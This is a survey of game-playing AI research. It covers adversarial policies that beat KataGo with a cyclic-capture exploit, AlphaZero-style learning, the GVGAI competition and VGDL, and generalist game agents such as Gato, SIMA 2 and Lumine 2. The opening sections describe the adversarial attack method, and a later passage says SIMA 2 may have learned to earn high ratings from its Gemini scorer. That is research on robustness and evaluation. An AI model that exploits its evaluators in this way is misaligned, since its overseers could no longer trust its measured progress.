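The first adversary beat KataGo's network, playing without search, in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked early passing with a simple rule and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

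This cyclic attack won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone who plays normally. Against the adversary, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

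One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and copied its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. His success shows that the adversary had not merely memorised a lucky sequence of moves. Go players had used KataGo for about three years without noticing the weakness.

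### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's developer, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, using a slightly different ring of stones.

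Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new adversary against each repaired program. The table shows how often the new adversary won when its target searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo with 17 months of training on cyclic positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
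| A transformer in place of the usual network | 78% |

The transformer was a test of one explanation for the weakness. Go programs normally use convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of the board and combine the results. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A transformer can relate any two points directly, but this one had the same weakness. It even lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it.

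Tseng and colleagues think the likely remaining cause is self-play, though they haven't shown it. A program that plays only copies of itself trains only on the positions those copies reach. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, rings rarely decide a game, and nothing corrects the network's estimate of them. DQN had a similar problem.

The repairs helped somewhat. A newly trained adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training a program to resist any particular attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so faster ways of finding attacks might make this repair much more effective. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

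The evidence shows that a program's average strength is a poor guide to its worst-case performance, even in a game with fixed rules where an attacker can only place stones. The attackers could practice without limit against a target that couldn't adapt, but so can anyone who can run a copy of a released model. Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable.

AlphaZero-style search is also weak in games with hidden information, as Li and colleagues found in Leduc poker.

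### Experience or human text?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that systems that imitate human data are running into its limits, and that future agents will gain most of their ability from acting and observing the results. They see learning from experience as the lasting lesson of the game programs, and think the field set it aside for a few years while it trained on human text.

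Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system descended directly from AlphaZero. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. A position is an unfinished proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A move is the next step of the proof, and a win is a complete proof. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by humans and generated about 100 million more.

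They can also point to reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train these by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as sums or programs that must pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without showing it any human examples of worked reasoning after its initial training on text.

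The opposing view is that initial training on text made these systems general, and that the methods from games improved them later. AlphaProof began as a language model, and most of its practice problems were human problems that another language model had translated into Lean. R1-Zero began as a model already trained on a large part of the internet.

The attempts to build general players out of AlphaZero are good evidence for this opposing view, because they relied on self-play alone for generality. Their method worked on many games but learned each one from scratch. Nobody has yet got the breadth of a language model from self-play, though hardly anyone has tried on a similar scale. Silver and Sutton themselves accept that the game programs never moved from closed problems with a clear score to open-ended ones.

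But training on human text doesn't explain how a system surpasses its human examples. AlphaZero beat programs built on decades of expert knowledge, and AlphaProof solved a problem that nearly all the contestants failed to solve. Both improved through trial and error against a checker that made no mistakes, and the results from reasoning models fit this pattern.

The record on search is more mixed. AlphaProof uses it heavily, but DeepSeek reported that it had trouble using Monte Carlo tree search for its reasoning models, partly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves and partly because it is hard to train a good value estimate for unfinished reasoning. DeepSeek got its results by having the model write complete answers and rewarding the correct ones.

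General agents got their breadth from text. They got much of their skill from experience, in areas where a computer can check the answer. The 2016 version of AlphaGo is probably the game program that best anticipated this combination, because it learned first from human experts' games and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero later did better without the human games, but Go's rules provide endless practice and a definite result, which few real jobs do.

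### What AlphaZero foretold

AlphaZero's results correctly forecast capability on tasks with a reliable checker but gave little evidence about other tasks. Its cycle of trying, checking and training on what worked is now standard for language models, but its practice of training a new network for each task, which DQN shared, has not lasted.

The match against a champion program was not a very informative test because it did not reveal a weakness that an amateur could exploit. Training an adversary against a frozen system was a much better test and deserves wider use on general agents. AlphaZero suggested that human data would soon be unnecessary, but nine years later general agents still start with it.

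## The General Video Game AI competition and later game languages

In 2014 Diego Perez (later Perez-Liebana) and colleagues, most of them at the University of Essex, started the General Video Game AI competition, usually called GVGAI, which gave programs one second to prepare for a video game they had never seen. AlphaZero, by comparison, trained for hours on thousands of chips before its matches.

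The organisers objected that single-game contests rewarded engineering specific to one game. In *General Video Game AI*, Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) recall a simulated car-racing contest whose entries got faster every year while relying more and more on racing-specific engineering. To prevent this, the organisers used new, secret games for each event, so they needed an easy way to write games.

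### A video game in a few lines

They wrote the games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Tom Schaul turned it into working software in 2013. Here is a small game in which the player fetches a key, avoids a bat and leaves through a door:

```
BasicGame
  SpriteSet
    wall   > Immovable
    key    > Immovable
    door   > Immovable
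    bat    > RandomNPC
    avatar > MovingAvatar
      nokey   >
      withkey >
  InteractionSet
    avatar wall  > stepBack
    bat wall     > stepBack
    nokey door   > stepBack
    nokey key    > transformTo stype=withkey killSecond=True
    door withkey > killSprite scoreChange=1
    avatar bat   > killSprite
  TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=door   limit=0 win=True
    SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
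  LevelMapping
    w > wall
    + > key
    g > door
    b > bat
    A > nokey
```

A separate file draws the level, with one character per cell:

```
wwwwwwww
wA..w.gw
w...w..w
w.+...bw
wwwwwwww
```

`SpriteSet` lists the objects, called sprites, and how each behaves. A `RandomNPC` wanders at random. `nokey` and `withkey` are two forms of the avatar, the sprite the player controls. `InteractionSet` defines what happens to the first sprite named when it touches the second. When the avatar touches the key, it changes from `nokey` to `withkey` and the key disappears. If it then touches the door, the door disappears and the player gains a point. `TerminationSet` ends the game with a win when no doors are left or a loss when no avatar is left.

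GDL, the Stanford competition's logic language, would need rules for movement and for every cell that stays the same. In VGDL, the game engine handles both. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) describes VGDL files as typically much shorter and easier to read. But a VGDL game can contain only what the engine's vocabulary covers. Perez-Liebana and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to write games that people enjoy and limits how deep the games can be.

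Changing a game takes seconds. If the last interaction becomes `bat avatar > killSprite`, the player hunts the bat instead of fleeing from it. The collection grew from 30 games in 2014 to 120 single-player and 60 two-player games in 2018. Some of the puzzles came from students' coursework at the IT University of Copenhagen.

### Planning with a simulator

In the planning track, programs had no access to the VGDL text. At each step they received the score, a record of past collisions, and the position of every sprite, identified by a number instead of a name. They could also use a forward model to try out moves in a copy of the game. They had 40 milliseconds to choose each real move.

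Entrants in 2014 could read ten training games. They could see their results on ten validation games but not the games themselves, and they had no access at all to the ten test games. Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues, in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, report these win rates:

| Program | Training games | Validation games | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS (winner) | 80% | 48% | 51% |
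| Organisers' sample MCTS (third) | 54% | 22% | 32% |
| Random moves | 10% | 8% | 16% |

The unseen games were probably harder for search, since the organisers' sample program lost an even larger share of its wins on them than the entrants did. Overfitting by the entrants may also have contributed to the drop.

The sample program used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and stored each position it reached in its tree, which is a mistake in a game with randomness. If the bat flies left the first time the program tries a move, every later simulation of that move continues from the position with the bat on the left. OLETS, by Adrien Couëtoux, stored only sequences of moves and reran the simulator each time, so its averages covered the different things the bat might do.

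A program called YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player planning contests held from 2014 to 2018. It first checks whether a game involves chance. If so, it uses a form of MCTS, and otherwise it searches for a complete winning sequence of moves. Another winner, YBCriber, abandons a position in its search unless it contains something new, such as a sprite in a cell that sprite had not occupied before.

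### No method led everywhere

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*, ran 23 programs on 49 games, 25 times each. The best program, NovTea, won 52% of the time, and Couëtoux's entry won 40%. Even in the groups of similar games where NovTea did best overall, it was the top program on only about a third of the games. No program won a single run of Dig Dug, Superman, RealPortals or RealSokoban (a box-pushing puzzle).

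Bontrager and colleagues also built a selector that chose between NovTea and Couëtoux's program based on whether the player has an action button and whether the player can die in each game. It won 57%, but they built and tested it on the same 49 games, so the gain on new games would probably be smaller.

Strong programs sometimes failed at simple games. In Camel Race, the player only has to hold "right" for long enough, but the winner of the 2014 competition scored no points because its search could not reach as far as the finish line. A program that mostly moved towards doors and collectable items came first in that game.

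Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mark Nelson gave MCTS up to 30 times the usual computing time. Its results improved only slightly, mainly through fewer losses rather than more wins. They also report that even the best approaches rarely won more than about half of the games in a competition set. Variants of MCTS and of evolutionary planning, the other popular method, struggled to win more than 25% of the games in the whole collection.

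### What the simulator was worth

The learning track, which began in 2017, took the forward model away. In its first year, programs had five minutes of thinking time to learn three levels of each game, then had to play two new levels. The organisers received four entries, and a simple form of Q-learning won. In 2018 the organisers published the three games and two levels of each in advance, and let entrants train for as long as they liked. One team entered two programs. These are the scores, averaged over the three hidden levels of each game:

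| Program | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | −0.7 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Random moves | −0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| DQN (organisers' sample) | 20.3 | 0 | not run |
| OLETS, with a forward model | 31.1 | 0.7 | 8.8 |

After 48 hours of training, the winner's play was barely distinguishable from random play. DQN's average on Game 1 came from a single score of 61.5, on a level that closely resembled a training level. On the game's other two levels it scored about as well as random moves, much like the Atari networks that failed on slightly altered games.

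This gap overstates the value of a simulator, because the learning track attracted few entries, while the planning contests drew more than 200. Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues suggest in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018) that problems with the track's software may have put people off. They trained three standard deep learning agents for a million frames on one level of each of eight games. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, the planners were still ahead on six, but on Seaquest, which involves a lot of chance, one learning agent scored almost twice as much as the best planner.

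Perez-Liebana and colleagues also describe a program that learned an approximate forward model under the 2017 rules. It beat that year's winner but did far worse than the best planners, which had the real model. In another experiment, researchers tested the 2014 and 2015 planning winners with inaccurate simulators or with some of their chosen moves replaced. YOLOBOT and other programs that relied on finding exact sequences of moves did badly, and the simple sample programs rose to the top of the rankings.

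A planner with an exact simulator doesn't need to know anything about keys beforehand, because it can simulate touching one and see what happens. A learner has to discover what keys do by playing, then remember it on the next level. Results from the planning track therefore gave little indication of how agents would do without a simulator.

### Faster languages for board games

Designers of board-game languages wanted to escape GDL's slowness. Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Games*, compare their own language with its predecessors.

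| Language | Chance and hidden information | How authors describe a game |
|---|---|---|
| GDL | No (added in GDL-II) | Logical rules, with no built-in board or pieces |
| Ludii | Yes | A few thousand ready-made terms for boards, pieces and moves |
| Regular Boardgames | No | A compact pattern of allowed plays on one board |
| Regular Games | Yes | A graph of very small steps |

Each arrow in a Regular Games graph has one small instruction, such as comparing two values or changing a value. To move in tic-tac-toe, a player follows a path of instructions that choose a row and column, check that the cell is empty, write an X there and pass the turn. If the check fails, the path is not a legal move. Game authors normally write in a more readable language, which software translates into the graph and then into C++.

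Miernik and colleagues prove that the language can express every finite turn-based game, including those with hidden information or chance, as long as the probabilities are rational numbers. The proof gives every position its own node in the graph, so the description it produces may be too large to write down.

To compare speeds, they counted how many random games each system could play per second on the same computer:

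| Game | Regular Games | Regular Boardgames | Ludii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,572 | 995 | 113 |
| Breakthrough | 82,135 | 50,977 | 3,365 |
| Connect Four | 1,297,176 | 914,514 | 55,858 |
| Hex (11×11) | 23,535 | 22,441 | 11,024 |
| Gomoku | 26,126 | 22,458 | 19,603 |

Regular Games is typically 10 to 20 times as fast as Ludii, but the advantage nearly disappears in Gomoku. Its lead over Regular Boardgames is modest and depends on game descriptions written specially for Regular Games. When software automatically translated the Regular Boardgames version of Hex, the speed fell to 2,447.

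Miernik and colleagues did not time GDL. Regular Boardgames played chess about 12 times as fast as GDL in earlier tests by Kowalski and Szykuła, who also worked on Regular Games. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Regular Games is roughly 18 times as fast as GDL at chess, though the tests used different machines.

### Language models on VGDL games

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on the competition's games. It translates the VGDL rules into English and draws the current position as a grid of characters. At each step the model receives the rules, some strategy advice, the grid and a list of coordinates, and replies with one action. By default it has no memory of earlier steps. It also has no simulator, unlike the planners, which had one but were not given the rules.

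The small model GPT-4o-mini played each of 540 levels from 118 games twice. It won 10% of the time and never won on 477 of the levels. Li and colleagues also report an overall score that includes the share of moves that changed something in the game, but that share is a poor guide to success. In Plants, 93% of GPT-4o-mini's moves had some effect, but it never won.

They then tested nine models on six games, with 25 attempts at each game. The table shows win rates for some of the models and for three of the older kinds of agent. The last column averages the six games.

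| Player | Aliens | Boulder Dash | Escape | Sokoban | RealSokoban | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 68% | 4% | 76% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 52% | 0% | 72% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 56% | 24% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56% | 68% | 24% | 0% | 76% | 54% |
| Sample MCTS | 100% | 28% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 24% | 32% |
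| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 64% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Gemini 3 Flash and OLETS tied on average but were good at different games. The models did better at Sokoban, where a careless push can make a level impossible, and DeepSeek won six of 25 attempts at RealSokoban, which none of the 23 programs had won in 2016. Search was better at Boulder Dash, which has large levels, falling rocks and fast enemies. With only 25 attempts, the true rate behind an 80% score could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. The game also waited while the models chose their moves, and o3-mini took about 36 seconds per move, 900 times the competition's limit.

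The models typically made basic errors, such as confusing rows with columns or treating distant objects as adjacent. Some, including a Gemini Pro model, lost track of the avatar when it picked up a key and changed from `nokey` to `withkey`, and behaved as if it had vanished. Others stood still for no reason or kept walking into a wall between them and the key. In lost games, the longest run of such useless moves averaged 137, compared with 14 in games they won. Adding a history of recent moves made no statistically reliable difference.

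Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is very far from solved, which was fair for the models they tested but may not hold for long. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3% on the six games, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 54%. The best models of December 2026 are considerably stronger than either.

### Tests and training grounds

Researchers now use game languages mainly to produce tests and training environments. GVGAI-LLM uses VGDL this way and emphasises that researchers can keep adding games as models improve. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) presents a board-game language that compiles to code for graphics chips. It ran between 3 and 450 times as fast as Ludii in a setup suited to training neural networks. The paper proposes using the language to study how well trained agents generalise, to evaluate computer-generated games and to test world models. Ludii is a partial exception,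 since its designers built it to record traditional games from around the world, and it now holds more than 1,400.

The GVGAI organisers anticipated this use too early, and their 2017 contest for programs that invent game rules received no entries. Generating good games automatically was also harder than VGDL made it look. *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* (Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, 2015) tried to evolve games that strong players would win much more often than weak ones. Some of the evolved games had lost their main challenge, such as one whose enemy couldn't hurt the player.

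The organisers predicted the next difficulty better. Their 2019 book, *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the hardest step might be getting a program to work out for itself what it has to do to win. ARC-AGI-3 now tests this ability directly.

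## One network for many games

In December 2016 OpenAI, then a year-old research laboratory, released Universe, software that let a program use a computer as a person does, by viewing the pixels of a remote desktop and sending key presses and mouse movements. Universe could turn almost any game, website or application into a test, so researchers would no longer have to write games in a special language such as VGDL.

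### OpenAI Universe

*Universe* (2016), OpenAI's launch post, lists a thousand environments. Most were small Flash games that ran in a web browser, and the rest included Atari games and 80 simple browser tasks, such as clicking a particular button or replying to an email in a simulated inbox. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could "flexibly apply its past experience" to master unfamiliar environments quickly. It blamed the lack of such an agent on researchers starting each network from random weights and letting it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials".

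Reinforcement learning from scratch did work on some of the games. One agent learned Pong in an hour. In a game played to 21 at four times normal speed, it won by 17 points, while people playing the same version lost by 11. Agents also did well at several racing games.

Browser tasks were harder, because random clicking almost never earns a reward. Universe's screen was 1,024 × 768 pixels, so a random click lands on a 100 × 30 pixel button about once in 260 tries. If the task needs three such clicks in the right order, about one attempt in 18 million succeeds. At one click a second, an agent would typically need more than a year and a half to see its first reward. OpenAI got past this by recording people doing the tasks and training the network to copy them, a method called behavioural cloning.

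Universe also made practice slow and rewards scarce. Its programs ran on a remote desktop with varying delays, and they ran more slowly than games on an Atari emulator. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI had to train a neural network to read the number off the screen.

OpenAI correctly warned at the launch of Universe that solving it would take an agent "far outside the reach of current techniques". In 2018 it replaced Universe with Retro, a library that runs old console games in emulators.

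Jack Clark, who worked on the launch, made a bolder forecast in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI (Clark, 2016). He suggested that environments and computation, rather than static datasets, were AI's new strategic battleground. For several years the opposite was closer to the truth, because language models got their abilities from an enormous static dataset of text. Environments became important again once developers had models good enough to learn from them, so the forecast was early and overlooked the need to build such models first.

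Computer-use agents, which are language-model agents that operate ordinary software from screenshots by clicking and typing, brought back Universe's interface. Unlike Universe's agents, they start with a model trained on a large part of the internet. Such a model can already predict that a button marked "Reply" is probably for replying, so it doesn't have to learn this by clicking at random.

### Gato and the multi-game decision transformer

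Before that, researchers tried to combine many specialists into one agent. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) introduced Gato in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained this DeepMind network on 604 tasks, and it plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights.

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (small units, each with a number) and predicts the next one. To use it for games and robots, Reed and colleagues had to turn everything into tokens:

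- *Text* becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000.
- *Images* become squares of 16 × 16 pixels, read from left to right and top to bottom like words on a page.
- *Button presses* are whole numbers already, so they need no conversion.
- *Continuous quantities*, such as the force on a robot's joint, go onto a scale from −1 to 1, which the program divides into 1,024 steps. Each step has its own token.

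Gato divides an 80 × 64 pixel picture into 20 squares, each one token. A separator and one button press bring each step of an arcade game to 22 tokens. Gato trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, enough for about 46 steps, or three seconds of play if each step lasts four frames.

Training then works much as it does for text. The network predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. Only text and actions count towards the error, since Gato doesn't need to draw the next screen. The game recordings came from agents that had learned each game separately by reinforcement learning. Gato learned to copy them and received no reward signal. Many tasks look alike at the start, so Reed and colleagues usually began with a recorded demonstration to show the network which task it faced.

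Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, although the specialist agents it had learned to imitate were better. The network was small, at 1.2 billion weights, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot.

The more interesting test for general play used four tasks that Reed and colleagues had kept out of training: the Atari game Boxing and tasks involving a pole on a cart, a simulated robot arm and a 3D maze world. They gave Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each and compared it with a network that started from random weights. Gato's earlier training generally helped on the other three tasks but gave no advantage on Boxing, even though it had included dozens of Atari games. Reed and colleagues point out that Atari games differ greatly in appearance,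 controls and strategy, which earlier researchers had also found to be an obstacle.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), from a Google team, did better on Atari. The team trained one network on recordings of 41 games and held out five more: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of learning, so they included a lot of bad play, and a network that simply copied them would sometimes play badly.

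The decision transformer avoids this by also predicting the return $R$, the total reward the player will go on to collect. Before it chooses an action, the program multiplies the probability of each possible return by

$$e^{\kappa (R-R_{\min})/(R_{\max}-R_{\min})},$$

with $\kappa = 10$, and then picks an action that fits the return it has drawn. Suppose the network gives a 90% chance to a return 30% of the way up the scale, and a 10% chance to one 80% of the way up. The multipliers are about 20 and 2,981, so the better return ends up with a probability of 94%. The network has seen both good and bad players, and this step makes it imitate the good ones.

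Overall the network played at close to human level. The team then gave it 1% of the usual recordings for each reserved game, roughly 500,000 steps or nine hours of play. Networks that had first trained on the 41 other games learned the new ones better than a network that started from nothing. So experience with other Atari games can help, but the networks still needed hours of recorded play of each new game to benefit from it. Nobody in either project expected the network to play an unfamiliar game well straight away.

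Both projects also depended on specialists, because somebody first had to train an agent on each Atari game. Training agents this way did not lead to a general agent on its own, but it supplied good examples for training one. The same order of work later helped with ordinary software. *SEAgent* (2025) describes a computer-use agent that learns from its own experience. A single model trained on all the programs at once did worse than models trained on one program each. The developers then trained the specialists first, taught a single model to copy their successful attempts, and let that model practise further. It beat both the directly trained model and the specialists combined.

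### SIMA and SIMA 2

In March 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). Instead of pursuing a high score, SIMA tries to follow typed instructions, such as "climb the ladder", in commercial 3D games. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. It learned over 600 skills, mostly short ones.

The first SIMA was a purpose-built network. Its image-recognition parts had been trained on other data, but it learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary people had used to describe the recorded play and couldn't write or reason in words. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) replaced this network with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model, and trained that model to act.

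SIMA 2 receives video frames and writes text, which software converts into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys. The model first learned to copy recordings of people playing. Some recordings came from pairs in which one person gave live instructions and the other played, so the instruction always came before the action. That isn't true when players describe their own recordings afterwards. Gemini Pro also wrote reasoning and dialogue for a small set of good recordings, so that the model would learn to connect its reasoning and dialogue with its actions. Finally, the model practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. For commercial games, the program often read text off the screen, as OpenAI had done in Universe.

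The language model let people give SIMA 2 a wider range of instructions. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it inferred that it should look for a red one. It also followed instructions in French and Chinese, although all its recorded play came with English instructions.

In its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced human players. The comparison somewhat understates human ability, because people had to meet the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 was still weak at fighting and gathering resources.

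The team also tested both agents on two games outside the training set, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by over 10 percentage points on each. In Minecraft, the first SIMA completed 2 of 50 kinds of task and SIMA 2 completed 26. ASKA is the cleaner test, because it came out only in June 2024, while Gemini's training data certainly included a great deal about Minecraft.

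For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded at 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. I think the most informative detail is that the team had to restrict the comparison to first attempts, because after two or three tasks people had learned how the game worked and no longer counted as beginners. SIMA 2 doesn't learn this fast. The SIMA Team also warns against reading much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

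SIMA 2 can improve at a new game through further training. One Gemini model sets tasks, another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the scores rose round after round until they passed 50, the mark for success, and approached those of human players. But Gemini's ratings were used both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning what earns high ratings.

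The tests least like the training games were informal. SIMA 2 played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, while a person gave it instructions. It also navigated photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces explorable scenes on request.

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, found the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. According to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius called real-time play from pixels alone "hard mode". Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), lists long tasks, precise control and the agent's short memory among the remaining problems. The agent needs the short memory to react quickly.

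### Lumine 2

A year later another agent got much further with long tasks. The first version of Lumine had already completed missions lasting hours. *Lumine* (2025) credits this to 2,400 hours of recorded play and a small open model that handles images and text. Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, describes a successor trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, the team built it on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba with 9 billion weights.

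Lumine 2 processes the screen and acts five times a second. It keeps the last 24 seconds in detail and a record of its earlier reasoning going back several minutes. The model and the game run at the same time on one consumer graphics card.

It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large role-playing game, in 23.7 hours and over 400,000 actions. It finished Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours and the opening storyline of Genshin Impact in 14.3. Zou describes it as the first agent to complete the whole main story of modern big-budget games. Faisal notes that the average person takes about 27 hours to finish Cyberpunk 2077, but people also stop to explore, so I wouldn't read much into the difference. Knowing how often the agent fails would be more useful, but the team gives no success rates or retry counts for individual games.

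Lumine 2 also finished Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was absent from its training data. The expansion has new territory, characters and plot, but its controls, menus and combat are largely those of the base game, which was in the training data. It is therefore closer to the altered Atari games on which Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN than to an unfamiliar game. Finishing a new storyline is still a big advance, since DQN's performance collapsed when Freeway got heavier traffic.

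Entirely unseen games are a stricter test. Of the 35 games in the evaluation, 14 were not in the training data, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero. Zou reports hours of meaningful progress in these games, a weaker claim than finishing the story. Honkai: Star Rail comes from the studio that makes Genshin Impact, so some of its conventions may have been familiar.

Zou concludes that pressing the right keys at the right time is no longer the main bottleneck. The recurring failures involve memory and in-context learning, which means learning from recent experience without changing the weights. If a character mentions a door code that the player needs an hour later, an agent that remembers only the last several minutes will have lost it. If a game introduces a new mechanic, a person learns it after trying it twice, as the beginners in the SIMA 2 tests did, while an agent that can't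 learn during play may keep making the same mistake.

### What produced the transfer

Unlike DQN and AlphaZero, these agents transferred skill to new games. They differ from those programs in at least three ways: they trained on many games, they imitated people, and the latest ones started from a language model. Most demonstrations changed several of these at once, so separating their effects takes some work.

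The number of games clearly matters to some extent. In the first SIMA project, an agent trained on all the games except one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, with software extracting the players' actions. Its project page reports that on unseen games the pretrained model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch. At that maximum, a rate of 40% would become 61%, which is useful but not transformative.

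Gato is the main evidence against relying on variety alone. It trained on hundreds of tasks, including dozens of Atari games, and this did not help it with Boxing. The first Lumine is further evidence, since it learned from Genshin Impact and could still play games it had never seen. A thousand games may not be necessary if the network starts with a lot of knowledge.

The evidence for training agents to copy human players is strong, at least for real-time play. In its ten training environments, the SIMA Team tested Gemini models that had not been trained on any gameplay. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable effort on the instructions. General knowledge, such as what an axe is for, doesn't include how far to move the mouse. These were 2025 models, and stronger ones may do better.

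A language model can get far in a game without such training when it doesn't have to control a character's movements directly. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents beat the game by writing programs to move their characters. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes an agent that completed the main quest of the game Dogwood, starting with no knowledge of it and no instruction except to win. The run took more than 45 minutes. The agent could also win by conquest or by diplomacy if testers asked for one or the other. The benchmark runs skipped the fights to save time, because the agent can get past a hard one by grinding, or repeating easy tasks until its character is strong enough.

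The language model's contribution beyond copying is harder to measure. The best evidence is the large jump from two kinds of Minecraft task to 26, but SIMA 2 also had an extra training game, better data and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate Gemini's effect. A clean experiment would train the same network on the same recordings, once from Gemini's weights and once from random ones, but the SIMA Team doesn't report one. SIMA 2's new abilities, such as recognising a campfire in a game that draws campfires differently or choosing the right button in an unfamiliar menu, do seem to rely on knowledge from text and images rather than from play.

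Training a language model to act in games can weaken its other skills. After such training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test, in relative terms. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest. I think they are noticeable for an agent that is supposed to be general, though far smaller than the total loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen after training on actions alone.

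I suspect that the language model contributed most to making agents general, and that imitating people gave them the control skills to use its knowledge. Adding more games helped with both, but less. None of the three enabled agents to learn quickly during play.

### What these agents predicted

Universe was an excellent prediction of what agents would be able to do. It is now normal to build one agent that uses both games and ordinary software through a screen, keyboard and mouse. *OmniActor* (2025) describes several projects that even use one model for both computer screens and 3D worlds. Gato's scores were modest, but it was a good sign that a single network could handle very different kinds of task.

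The Universe team was half right about method. They expected experience across many tasks to produce general ability, and mentioned copying people mainly as a way to get started. Copying turned out to be central, and the approach also needed text. Gato's method has lasted better, since SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 are also transformers that learned largely from recordings. TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026) reports that researchers at the gaming company miHoYo have released their own models that play by keyboard and mouse.

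The Universe software is no longer used as a test, but researchers still judge success from what appears on the screen and still hold out whole games. A held-out game is now a weaker test, because a language model may have read a walkthrough of it during training.

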